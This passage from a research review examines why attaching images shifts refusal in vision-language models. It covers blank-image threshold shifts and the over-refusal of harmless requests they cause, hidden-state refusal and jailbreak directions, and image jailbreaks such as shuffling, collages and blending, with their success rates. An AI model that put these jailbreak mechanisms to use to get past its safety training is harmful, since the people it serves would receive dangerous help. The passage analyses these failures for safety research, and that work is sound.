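The researchers used 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones from the OR-Bench benchmark. None of the requests mentions an image. They sent each request alone and then with a plain white image, and a judge model labelled every answer as a refusal or not. A second judge model gave the same label for 95.3 percent of the answers.

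The blank image moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, counting only changes whose 95 percent interval excluded zero. Ten of these settings became stricter and seven became looser. Sixteen of the 17 changes still met this criterion with a wider interval that allows for 22 comparisons. The table gives eight of the 22 settings.

| Setting | Harmful refused, text → blank image | Harmless refused, text → blank image | Change in c | Change in d′ |
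|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | −0.73 | −0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% | −0.69 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% | −0.52 | −0.47 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% | −0.48 | +0.14 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | +0.29 | −0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 97.5% → 93.4% | 50.8% → 27.8% | +0.54 | +0.11 |
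| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | +0.85 | +0.01 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 90.7% → 71.0% | 22.9% → 3.0% | +0.95 | +0.36 |

The normal curves of equal width are an assumption, so the researchers also checked the result without them. Within each set of requests, they compared how many the model newly refused with how many it newly answered. In 14 settings, the change was clear for both harmless and harmful requests, and in all 14, refusals of both kinds rose or fell together.

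In some models, adding an image also changed sensitivity, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Sensitivity fell clearly in 8 settings, rose in 3 and did not clearly change in 11. Pixtral-12B counts as having a looser threshold, but with the image it refused half as many harmful requests and slightly more harmless ones, so most of its change was a loss of sensitivity. An attacker may also gain less than the fall in refusals suggests, because the judge did not check whether the answers contained harmful material.

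Averaged across all 22 settings, refusal of harmful requests fell only from 85.6 to 82.9 percent, because increases in some models offset decreases in others. The small average effect of adding a noise image in *MMJailBench* could hide similar differences among its 16 models.

Attaching an image made some models refuse more and others refuse less. This is a problem for the idea that images simply move a model out of reach of its safety training, which should make models refuse less. Liu, Shang and colleagues studied LLaVA and a closely related model, and one version of LLaVA also refused less in this test. Their explanation may be correct for those models but not apply to newer ones.

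### Why some models become stricter

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the direction differs, but the training of the two LLaVA versions they tested may help explain it. Zong and colleagues removed harmful material from the training data for the Clean version and added their visual safety dataset, VLGuard, for the Mixed version. A blank image made the Clean version less strict and the Mixed version stricter. The Mixed version may have learned from VLGuard to be stricter whenever a picture is present. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a similar side effect, in which models trained on visual safety data often refuse harmless combinations of pictures and text.

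This can't account for every case. InternVL3.5-8B became looser with its reasoning mode off and stricter with it on, although the model and its training were the same. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern. The edition that reasons before answering became looser, and the other edition became stricter. So reasoning has no consistent effect on the direction of the shift either.

### Photographs, image size and filler text

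Zhang and colleagues tested whether the blankness of the image mattered by replacing it with either the same everyday photograph for every request or a rotation of twenty different photographs. Across the 22 settings, the threshold changes with the blank image correlated at 0.97 with those for the single photograph and 0.93 with those for the twenty. The average change, ignoring direction, was 0.42 with the blank image and 0.43 with either the single photograph or the twenty.

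The content of an image made little difference in most settings, but it can change the size of the effect. In Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, the blank image moved the threshold by 0.64 towards refusal, while the twenty photographs moved it by only 0.12. In GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning off, the blank image barely moved the threshold, but the twenty photographs moved it by 0.54 away from refusal.

In a second run on 17 of the settings, the researchers varied the size and number of blank images. Fifteen of these settings had shown a clear change in the first run, and none of them reversed direction. Where a smaller image was possible, it usually had at least 77 percent of the standard image's effect. Four small images sometimes had a much larger effect than one. In Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, for example, the change grew from 0.63 to 1.24.

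An image also makes the input longer, often by hundreds of tokens. To test whether length alone moves the threshold, the researchers replaced the image with neutral filler text of the same number of tokens. In 9 of the 15 settings, the filler moved the threshold far less than the image did, and in 2 it moved the threshold in the opposite direction. In the remaining 4, the filler moved it about as far as the image or further. In one of these, Gemma-3-12B, the filler moved it by 0.85 and the image by 0.65, both towards refusal. Added length could explain the whole effect in those 4 settings, but not in most of the others.

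### Does refusal depend mainly on the text?

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* seems to contradict these results, because it concludes that refusal depends primarily on the text rather than the image. In its tests, adding a blank image to directly harmful requests changed the refusal rate by less than 2 percentage points in six of the ten models. The largest change was in Qwen3-VL-2B, which refused 85.6 percent of the requests as text and 95.6 percent with a blank image.

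Zhang and colleagues reject this conclusion because a blank image alone changed refusal in most of their settings. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests. The earlier study selected harmful requests that models refused very reliably as text, and its harmless requests were ordinary instructions that models almost never refused. Few requests of either kind were close to the refusal threshold, so even a large shift in the threshold would have changed few decisions.

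The measurements agree well for Qwen3-VL-8B, which both studies tested. Adding a blank image raised its refusal rate for harmful requests from 97.0 to 98.5 percent in the earlier study and from 96.9 to 98.5 percent in the later one. The effect was large only for harmless requests that sound risky, where refusals rose by 27 points.

The reply is too strong if "primarily" means that the text matters more than the image. Sensitivity measures how much z changes when the request is harmful instead of harmless, and the threshold shift measures how much z changes, on average, when an image is added. In text-only use, sensitivity ranged from 0.94 to 2.54 across the 22 settings, and in every setting it was larger than the blank image's shift. The request's text therefore influenced refusal more than the presence of an image did, even though the harmless requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones.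 But adding an image was enough to change the outcome for many requests near the threshold.

Evidence from inside the models in the earlier study is compatible with this. In each model, the study identified between 48 and 130 neurons, single numbers inside the network, that help produce refusals of harmful text. When these neurons were fixed at their average values for safe requests, refusal of directly harmful requests fell by an average of 43 points across eight conditions, seven of which included an image. Doing the same to neurons found with harmful pictures changed refusal by only about 1 point. Models thus seem to refuse harmful text through much the same mechanism with or without an image, but an image could still make that mechanism easier or harder to trigger.

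### Where the image acts

Zhang and colleagues used causal attention to narrow down where an image has its effect. An image placed after the request cannot change the hidden states of the request's words, because under causal attention each token is affected only by the tokens before it. Yet the refusal threshold still moved clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order.

The image must then act on the tokens after the request, which include the image tokens, the fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, and the answer. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that the safety mechanisms of text models tend to rely on those fixed tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the image affects the final decision to refuse or answer. But the later tokens can draw on both the request and the image, so the result does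 not show whether the model's assessment of the request itself has changed.

The researchers next kept the image in the input but stopped every later token from attending to it. If the image affects refusal through attention, refusal should return to its text-only level. In MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning off, the image had lowered refusal of harmful requests from 93.9 to 67.9 percent, and blocking attention to it raised refusal to 96.0 percent. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the image had raised refusals of 100 harmless requests from 46 to 82, and blocking attention lowered them to 55.

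The block also undid part of the effect in both LLaVA versions, recovering 25.8 of the 31.9 points lost on harmful requests in the Clean version. LLaVA receives the image before the request, so the block also affected how the model processed the request's words, and this test can't separate the two routes. In Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, tested on 100 requests, the change was too small to be clear.

With attention to the image blocked, MiMo-VL refused 52.7 percent of harmless requests, compared with 42.6 percent when it received only text. The image's content cannot have caused this difference, because the model could not attend to it. The cause may be the block itself or the unused image tokens, which still shift the positions of later tokens in the sequence. The experiment shows that much of the image's effect on refusal comes through attention to it, but the figures do not measure that share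 exactly.

### Refusal directions

Each hidden state corresponds to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a refusal direction, researchers run many harmful and harmless requests through a model, average the hidden states of the last input token for each group and subtract one average from the other:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that this direction affects whether text models refuse. When the researchers removed the part of each hidden state that lies along r, chat models that had refused nearly all harmful requests refused far fewer. Adding r made models refuse harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for different categories of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons or because a request is unclear. But steering a model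 along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, much like moving one threshold.

Researchers can use a refusal direction to measure an image's effect inside the model. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's hidden state for an input containing an image with its hidden state for the same input when a written description replaces the image. Projecting the difference onto the refusal direction gives the distance the image has moved the state along that direction. The projection excludes movement at right angles to it, which may represent the image's colours or layout.

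Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, made a similar comparison on two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They trained classifiers on the hidden states of text-only requests to distinguish safe from unsafe ones, then applied these classifiers to requests with images. The classifiers labelled about 95 percent of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70 percent of the unsafe ones. Adding images seemed to have moved the hidden states of both kinds of request towards those of safe text.

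They also measured the cosine similarity between this movement and the direction from unsafe to safe text, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was above 0.7 for harmful inputs that got past refusal and below 0.2 for those that did not. Blank images also moved the hidden states towards the safe side, so Zou and colleagues attribute part of the movement to the presence of an image. The comparison of successful and failed inputs shows only a correlation, because the two groups contained different requests and pictures.

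Zhang and colleagues looked for the same kind of movement in five of their models. They used a direction from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that separates refused requests from answered ones at the last input token. They worked out how a text-only request's position along this direction relates to its chance of refusal, then used that relation to predict refusal from the hidden states when an image was attached.

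The predicted change was 56 percent of the observed change in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and 81 percent in LLaVA Clean. For MiMo-VL, it had the right sign but was about twice as large as the observed change. In Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed, the position along the refusal direction hardly moved, although refusal rose by 19 and 15 points. Movement along a refusal direction therefore describes the effect in only some models.

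The last experiment altered the hidden states of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, using a method adapted from *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues calculated the average change that a blank image made to the hidden state of the last input token at a middle layer. Adding this change to 100 harmless text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it when the same requests included the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect.

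Altering one token at one layer reproduced about half of the image's effect without an image in the input. This is good evidence that the change in the hidden state causes some of the extra refusals in this model. The researchers could not usefully run the same test on harmful requests because the model refused 97 of 100 with or without an image. The intervention therefore shows how an image can cause over-refusal, but a jailbreak would require the hidden state to shift in the opposite direction.

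### The jailbreak-related shift

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, used a line that concerns jailbreaks more directly. A refusal direction usually runs between harmful and harmless requests, which differ in subject as well as in how the model responds. Their jailbreak direction runs between two groups of harmful inputs, those that the model refused and those that it answered:

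d = (μ(jailbroken) − μ(refused)) / ‖μ(jailbroken) − μ(refused)‖.

For a request T with an image I, they subtract the text-only hidden state from the one with the image. The jailbreak-related shift s is the part of this change that lies along d:

Δh = h(I, T) − h(T),

s = Δh · d.

A large positive s means that the image moved the input from the refused group towards the jailbroken one. Dividing s by the length of Δh gives the share of the movement that lies along d, which makes inputs and layers comparable. This share tended to be above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs.

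The measure is partly circular because the researchers use jailbreak outcomes to define d, the direction meant to explain those outcomes. Jailbroken inputs will therefore tend to lie further along d. The researchers reduced this problem by calculating d from the HADES dataset and applying it to others, where successful jailbreaks still had larger shifts than refused inputs. Directions calculated from three datasets and three kinds of image were also similar, with cosine similarities above 0.7 at the layer they compared.

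Their intervention is stronger evidence. They took harmful inputs that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused and pushed the hidden states along d. The model then gave harmful answers to between 67.7 and 80.1 percent of them. This shows that movement along d can cause a jailbreak in that model, but not that every image attack works this way.

The same study found that the effect also depends on what the image shows. Wei, Li and colleagues started with pure noise and gradually revealed pictures related to harmful requests. As more of each picture became visible, both the jailbreak-related shift and the attack success rate rose. In another test, they ranked five generated pictures for each request by how closely they matched its text. Closer matches had larger shifts and higher success rates.

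This need not contradict the photograph results. Zhang and colleagues used everyday photographs unrelated to the requests, so their results may show only the effect of attaching any image. A picture that matches a harmful request could add to that effect. This is compatible with Yin and colleagues' finding that harmless and jailbreak images moved hidden states in nearly the same direction and differed mainly in how far. But Wei, Li and colleagues tested the effect of picture content only on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that refuses less often when an image is attached. In a model that refuses more often with an image, related content might either strengthen that caution or overcome it.

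### Attacks that already include an image

The presence of an image can help explain why text and image requests get different results, but most experiments on unusual images compare one image with another. In the GPT-4o collage experiment, every version of the request came as an image, yet photographs had a much larger effect than noise panels. Something other than the presence of an image must have caused this difference. The same is true of the difference between unaltered and blended images in the GPT-4V tests.

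An image could lower or raise the refusal threshold in every version of such an experiment, which would affect where the rates start. The direction of the shift in GPT-4o is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues tested only open models that they ran themselves. A threshold shift could also magnify the effect of content. If an image brings a request close to the threshold, a small further change in the request's apparent risk can decide whether the model refuses. The explanations could then be combined, but the difference between noise and photographs would still come from the picture's content.

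Comparisons between text and pictures depend on whether attaching an image makes the model more or less cautious. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers far more often to requests expressed as scenes than to typed ones. If they used the Instruct edition, a blank image should have made the model more cautious, so the scenes succeeded despite that effect. If they used the Thinking edition, attaching any image could have caused part of the increase. Sending the original typed requests with a blank image would show how much.

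## Does the model misread the request, or read it and fail to refuse?

A model that gives harmful help with an altered picture may not have recognised the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. The competing explanations disagree most on this point. Better vision should make models safer if they now see altered pictures too poorly to recognise harm. But if they recognise the harm and still don't refuse, better vision could make them less safe, because they could answer harmful requests in pictures they can't read today. Something similar has happened with text. Llama3-8B gave no harmful answers to coded requests until Li, Sovrano and colleagues taught it to read the code.

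A model that fully helps with a harmful request has understood the task, but it may not have recognised that the task is harmful, much as someone can fetch a bottle without knowing that it holds poison. Recognising what a picture shows and recognising that a request is harmful are different abilities, so a study has to measure both.

### Success rises and then falls

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, varied the strength of three attacks. They changed the number of blocks in shuffled images, the number of photographs added to collages, and the share of the unrelated picture in blended images, while keeping the requests and the judge model the same. They tested the attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Doubao-1.6, a commercial model from ByteDance.

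| Attack | Model | Weakest setting | Highest rate | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | GPT-4o | 47.5% | 60.5% | 38.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 50.5% | 64.0% | 42.5% |
| | Doubao-1.6 | 57.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| Collage | GPT-4o | 25.5% | 39.5% | 29.5% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 28.0% | 42.0% | 21.0% |
| | Doubao-1.6 | 27.0% | 40.0% | 28.0% |
| Blending | GPT-4o | 14.5% | 26.5% | 15.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 18.0% | 29.5% | 17.5% |
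| | Doubao-1.6 | 15.5% | 26.0% | 17.5% |

In all nine cases, the jailbreak succeeded most often at an intermediate setting. The researchers call this range "weak-OOD" (OOD means out-of-distribution). Only the shuffling test starts from an unaltered picture. The weakest collage already has added photographs, and the weakest blend already contains some of the unrelated picture.

The falls are more certain than some of the rises. With 200 requests per setting, shuffling raised the number of harmful answers from Doubao-1.6 by only nine before lowering it by 37. Picking the highest of several rates also makes a rise more likely to appear by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all nine.

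When a harmful picture is blended with an unrelated one, attack success is almost certain to fall as the unrelated picture's share approaches 100 percent, because neither a person nor a model could still make out the harmful picture. A failed attack at that point provides no evidence about the model's vision. *Towards Effective MLLM Jailbreaking Through Balanced On-Topicness and OOD-Intensity* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which safety filters tend to block requests that stay close to the harmful topic, while very unusual inputs get past the filters but no longer convey the original intent.

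The collage attack succeeded less often once there were too many photographs, which is a problem for the simplest form of the Distraction Hypothesis. The panels may have become too small to read, or the model may have stopped following its task.

Zhou and colleagues also tried milder changes on GPT-4.1. Adding noise, compressing the image and moving the picture within the frame all turned some refusals into answers, while rotating it had less effect. However, they counted only switches from refusal to answer, and a model whose answers vary from run to run would make some of those switches even with an unaltered image.

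### Refusals and harm labels under shuffling

Zhou and colleagues explain the rise and fall by proposing that refusal fails sooner than understanding as an alteration grows stronger.

To test this, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini every picture in MM-SafetyBench, unshuffled and at four strengths of shuffling. In one test, the model labeled each picture and its question as harmful or harmless. In the other, it received the same picture and question as an ordinary request, and the researchers recorded how often it refused. They later repeated both tests on GPT-5 and scored the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5.

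| Measure | Unshuffled | Mildest | Second | Third | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, harm labels right | 38.80% | 37.64% | 37.87% | 35.85% | 34.02% |
| GPT-4o-mini, requests refused | 84.11% | 73.52% | 67.98% | 65.52% | 63.08% |
| GPT-5, harm labels right | 5.61% | 21.64% | 17.44% | 16.76% | 15.54% |
| GPT-5, requests refused | 97.74% | 91.10% | 90.36% | 86.00% | 85.23% |
| GPT-5, harmfulness score | 1.45 | 2.24 | 2.06 | 1.92 | 1.73 |

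On GPT-4o-mini, the mildest shuffle lowered refusals by 12.6 percent and correct harm labels by 3.0 percent, both relative to their starting levels, so refusals fell about four times as much. The strongest shuffle lowered refusals by 25.0 percent and correct harm labels by 12.3 percent, so refusals fell about twice as much. Most of the drop in correct harm labels appeared only with stronger shuffling, as the explanation predicts.

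However, the harm labels are a poor measure of understanding. Even when the pictures were intact, GPT-4o-mini labelled fewer than 40 percent of the requests correctly but refused 84 percent of them, so in at least 45 percent of cases it refused a request that it would not have labelled harmful. Some of these refusals may have had other grounds, since the benchmark includes requests for legal opinions, which a model might decline without considering them harmful. But if refusals depend so little on what the labels measure, labels that stay stable after shuffling can't show that the model still recognised whatever had made it refuse. The correctly labelled requests may also have been the most obvious ones, which would be the easiest to recognise after shuffling.

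The GPT-5 results are stranger because, taken literally, they mean that GPT-5 recognised harm almost three times as often in the most scrambled pictures as in intact ones. A third test, which asked for key phrases describing the picture alone, gave a similar result. The similarity between these phrases and the benchmark's own key phrases was 0.189 for intact pictures, 0.239 at the mildest shuffle and 0.193 at the strongest.

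Cutting up a picture is unlikely to make it easier to understand. GPT-5 may have scored lower on the intact pictures because it refused to label or describe many of them, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. Shuffling would then have made it more willing to answer the test questions, as it did with the harmful requests. In that case, the test of understanding partly measures refusal. Recording refusals separately from wrong labels would show whether this happened.

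A comparison of four versions of LLaVA-v1.5 is easier to interpret. One version had received extra safety training and gave no harmful answers to 168 requests with intact pictures. Shuffling the pictures raised the attack's success rate on this version, though the rate peaked before the strongest setting. The standard versions already answered many of the requests, and shuffling mostly lowered the attack's success rate on them. They had little refusal left to weaken, so shuffling could mainly damage their understanding or their ability to answer. So, at least in these models, shuffled pictures were less clear than intact ones, and shuffling could help an attack only if it weakened refusals more than it damaged the answers.

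### Testing the formal account

Zhou and colleagues write the chance that an attack succeeds at strength s as a product of three probabilities:

A(s) = I(s) · [1 − r(s)] · q(s).

Here I is the chance that the model still understands the harmful intent, r is the chance that it refuses a request it has understood, and q is the chance that it gives the harmful help requested if it has understood the request and not refused. The last term accounts for replies that don't refuse but are vague or beside the point.

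A slightly stronger alteration raises success if the relative gain from fewer refusals exceeds the combined relative losses in I and q, and success peaks where the two are equal. The equation follows from the definitions of the three probabilities, so no experiment could disprove it, and it is informative only when each term has been measured.

We can roughly estimate how often GPT-4o-mini understands a request and doesn't refuse it by calculating I · (1 − r), using the rate of correct harm labels for I and the overall refusal rate for r. The result is 6.2 percent for intact pictures and 10.0, 12.1, 12.4 and 12.6 percent at the four strengths of shuffling, so it rises with each increase in strength. On GPT-5, the same product is higher at the two strongest settings than at the mildest, although the harmfulness of the answers peaked at the mildest. The measured loss of understanding is therefore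 too small to explain why strong shuffling stops working. Either the labels missed a larger loss, or the models understood the requests but gave less useful answers, which would lower q. The estimate is approximate because r should cover only requests that the model understood, and the study doesn't report that figure.

The equation also leaves open why refusal should be more fragile than understanding. For this, the researchers turn to the coverage explanation and state it as two conditions. Let x be the original input, x′ the altered one, P the pre-training data and S the safety data. The distance d from an input to a dataset is the cosine distance to its nearest example, calculated from the vectors that a fixed encoder produces. A successful alteration should satisfy

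d(x′, P) ≤ d(x, P) + δ₁,

d(x′, S) ≥ d(x, S) + δ₂, with δ₂ > δ₁ ≥ 0.

The altered input may move only slightly away from the pre-training data but must move clearly away from the safety data.

Zhou and colleagues did not calculate either distance for the models they attacked, whose training data are secret, and they describe the assumed gap between the datasets as a conceptual approximation. Even if the data were available, the two conditions would not distinguish the coverage explanation from its rivals, because they don't depend on how odd a picture looks. An ordinary photograph of a situation missing from the safety data could meet both conditions, so they fit the innocent-looking scenes of Wu, Cheng and colleagues as well as a shuffled picture. A model may also generalize its refusals to pictures far from any safety example, in which case the second distance would not predict what it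 refuses.

The researchers acknowledge that their measurements don't establish a cause, and they list other reasons why refusal might fail first. Deciding whether to refuse may require finer distinctions than recognising what a picture shows. If so, a small loss of detail would affect refusals first, even if the safety training had included many shuffled pictures. Many refused requests may also lie close to the refusal threshold.

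### Separate signals for harm and refusal

If models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, it is more plausible that they can recognize a harmful request and still fail to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found this separation in text models. The researchers compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which includes the fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. They chose these positions because removing the fixed tokens made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, even though the instruction was unchanged.

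They then looked at requests where the model had made a mistake. At the end of the instruction, the model's states for harmful requests it had answered were close to its states for harmful requests it had refused, so the states reflected whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole input, the states for those same answered requests were close to the states for harmless requests the model had answered, so they reflected whether the model refused. Each position gave a direction, and in Llama 2 the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

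Steering the models along these directions provided causal evidence. The researchers asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm and told them to reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". If the refusal direction had represented harm, it should also have produced "Certainly". But "No" resembles a refusal, so the refusal direction may have pushed the models towards that word whether or not they represented the request as harmful. In a discussion of the work, the researchers described the refusal direction as a shallow signal that makes the model produce refusal words.

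Zhou and colleagues cite this work but reverse the two positions. They state that models encode harmfulness at the last token of the whole input and refusal at the last token of the instruction, and they based their internal measurements on that assumption. For 100 requests that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had refused, they compared the hidden states at the end of the whole input before and after shuffling, and treated the similarity as a measure of retained intent. At the end of the instruction, they measured how closely the hidden state matched 50 refusal words. Under mild shuffling, the similarity stayed high, but the match with refusal words dropped sharply in the middle and later layers.

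If Qwen2.5-VL represents harm and its decision whether to refuse at the same positions as text models do, the intent score is measured at the decision position and the refusal score at the harm position. Swapping the labels would not simply reverse the conclusion, because the scores differ in more than position. The intent score measures any similarity between two hidden states, including similarity in format or wording, so it might stay high even if the model no longer recognised the harm. These measurements therefore add little to the evidence from the models' answers.

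### Recognising harm and answering anyway

A model may miss the harm under one attack and recognise it under another. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B under three kinds of text jailbreak, using the positions from the earlier work. Jailbreaks that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Rewording requests did the reverse, and disguising them as computer code suppressed both signals. Evidence about shuffled pictures may therefore not apply to blends or collages.

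The reworded requests also show a limit of this approach, because the model answered them even though its refusal signal was active. In all three cases, harm became easier to detect in the hidden states once the model began writing its answer, though less so for the code. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model recognises harmful content as it produces it. But they found this later signal by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may partly reflect the words already written.

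*SafeDepth* (2026) also reports that for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model's hidden states indicated danger at a middle layer, but the model still gave a harmful answer. However, models do not always use the signals that researchers can read in them. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites research in which changing the directions found by classifiers that read these signals had no effect on behaviour.

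Evidence from video is closer to the case of altered pictures. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately six open models could label four main attributes of harmful videos. The models' average accuracy ranged from 81 to 96 percent. When the researchers paired harmful videos with harmless-sounding questions on the same subject, the models gave harmful answers 48.33 percent of the time and refused 14.22 percent of the time. With openly harmful questions, they gave harmful answers 35.84 percent of the time and refused 53.05 percent of the time.

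Models that understood the videos better were not consistently safer. InternVL3.5-8B labelled the videos most accurately but still gave harmful answers 49.1 percent of the time. In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless question produced a weaker internal refusal signal than a harmful written question. Poor vision is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. However, a model can label what a video shows without recognising the harmful purpose behind a question about it. Six models with different safety training are also too few to show how understanding affects refusal.

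Zhang, Fu and colleagues also instructed the models to consider harmful content in the video before deciding whether to answer. The rate of harmful answers fell from 48.33 to 0.80 percent. If the models still answered questions about harmless videos under the same instruction, this would be strong evidence that they could already detect the danger without it.

A model's answer can show that it has read a picture. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7 percent of openly harmful requests when they were text only and 76.9 percent when a harmful picture was attached. In about half of the cases where the model answered only with the picture attached, it referred to the picture before complying. It had evidently understood some of what the picture showed, and perhaps treated it as a reason to help.

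### Blends and uncertain intent

Jeong and colleagues argue that a blended picture leaves the model unsure whether the request is malicious, citing GPT-4V's own ratings of its uncertainty. In their account, the model first becomes worse at recognizing harm and then refuses less as a result. This differs from Zhou and colleagues' account, in which the model still largely recognizes harm after a mild blend but fails to refuse.

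Neither study shows whether the model misreads blended requests or reads them and fails to refuse. Zhou and colleagues measured attack success on blends, but they tested harm labels and refusals only on shuffled pictures. In Jeong and colleagues' test, blending lowered GPT-4V's maliciousness ratings for requests about bombs but left them fairly high. This is consistent with either a model that partly fails to recognize the harm or one that refuses only when the evidence of harm is strong. The rating prompt may also have affected the result. According to *Supplementary Material for Playing the Fool* (2025), the prompt described the model as a member of a red team, a group that looks for weaknesses in a system, who was helping with safety research.

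The two explanations imply different results for models that are better at recognizing both objects in a blend. If uncertainty is the cause, these models should be surer of the intent and refuse more often. If refusal fails even when the model understands the request, the attack should work on heavier blends, because these models would still understand them. The success rates for blending on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are too similar to favor either explanation, and the study did not measure how well either model recognized the blended objects.

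### How well current models see altered pictures

GPT-4o-mini was an unfortunate choice for measuring understanding. *Evaluating the Semantic-to-Geometric Gap in Adversarial Defenses Against Vision-Language Model-Based Plagiarism* (2026) tested how well models solve problems presented as technical diagrams, with and without visual disturbances. On clean diagrams, GPT-4o-mini scored between 0 and 10 percent on the reported measures, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 90 and 100 percent. Results from a model with such weak vision may not apply to stronger ones.

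In one test, disturbing the diagrams lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's consistency across repeated tries to 70 percent, but the majority answer was still correct for every disturbed diagram. An attacker who can resend a picture needs the model to read it correctly only once.

Newer models still have trouble with shuffled material. *Order Matters* (2026) shuffled the panels of Chinese picture jokes and asked models to recover the original order. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 75.2 percent of 868 items, GPT-5.5 on 57.8 percent, and the best of three open models on 27.4 percent. Most image jailbreaks require something easier of the model. A model that can't restore the order of a story may still recognise every object in it, so these scores probably understate how well the models could understand a shuffled harmful picture.

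*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B where a lesion was in a scan. Random shuffling changed 10 to 22 percent of their answers. Rewording the question changed 9 to 15 percent, so part of the effect of shuffling may be ordinary instability. Most answers stayed the same, which suggests that the models could still use much of the shuffled material.

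A model may answer correctly without having seen the altered picture properly. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tests for this by changing classic visual illusions so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, then checking whether models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, change their answers. A model could similarly recognise a fragment of a common picture of a weapon and fill in the rest from memory. That might be enough for it to give harmful help, but the model's vision would seem better than it is.

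These tests suggest that leading commercial models can read many altered pictures, though they make more errors than on intact ones, and that small open models are much worse at it. Because the tests used harmless material, they don't show whether a model that reads a harmful altered picture also recognises the harm.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Researchers could answer the question more directly by testing understanding and refusal on the same pictures. For each harmful request, they would use separate conversations to ask the model to describe the altered picture, to judge whether the request is harmful, and to carry it out. If the model refused to describe the picture or judge the request, they would count that separately from a wrong answer. They could then calculate how often the model refuses requests it recognises as harmful, which overall rates don't show.

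Suppose a model recognises the harm in 80 of 100 requests with intact pictures and refuses 76 of those 80, or 95 percent. With shuffled pictures, it recognises the harm in only 60. If it refuses 57 of those 60, the rate is still 95 percent, and the extra failures come from missing the harm. If it refuses only 40, the rate falls to 67 percent, so the model has also become less likely to refuse when it recognises the harm.

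The researchers would also have to check that the alteration had not removed the harmful meaning. *MMAligner* (2026) includes such a check for text requests rewritten as text with pictures. Two judge models compared the intent of each request before and after rewriting, and its researchers examined whether the answers that were not refusals addressed that intent. Human viewers could compare blended and shuffled pictures with the originals in the same way, which would identify the pictures that nobody could read.

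Researchers could check whether an open vision-language model carries its harm and refusal signals at the same two positions as text models, and if so, measure them there. A strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal would suggest that the model recognised the harm but failed to refuse, while a weak harm signal would suggest that it didn't recognise the harm. The jailbreak-related shift can't distinguish these explanations, because its direction runs from refused to answered inputs regardless of why the model answered. If adding the harm direction to the hidden states restored refusals of shuffled harmful requests but had little effect on shuffled harmless ones, the model probably hadn't recognised the harm.

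The most direct test would improve the model's vision and leave its safety training alone. Researchers would train one copy of a model to describe harmless shuffled pictures and another to describe the same pictures unshuffled, then give both copies shuffled harmful requests. If the first copy refused more often, poor vision had kept the model from recognizing the harm. If it gave more harmful help instead, the model had been misreading requests that it would otherwise have answered. The training should consist only of descriptions, so that the model does not learn to answer anything shuffled.

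## How far the reported success rates can be trusted

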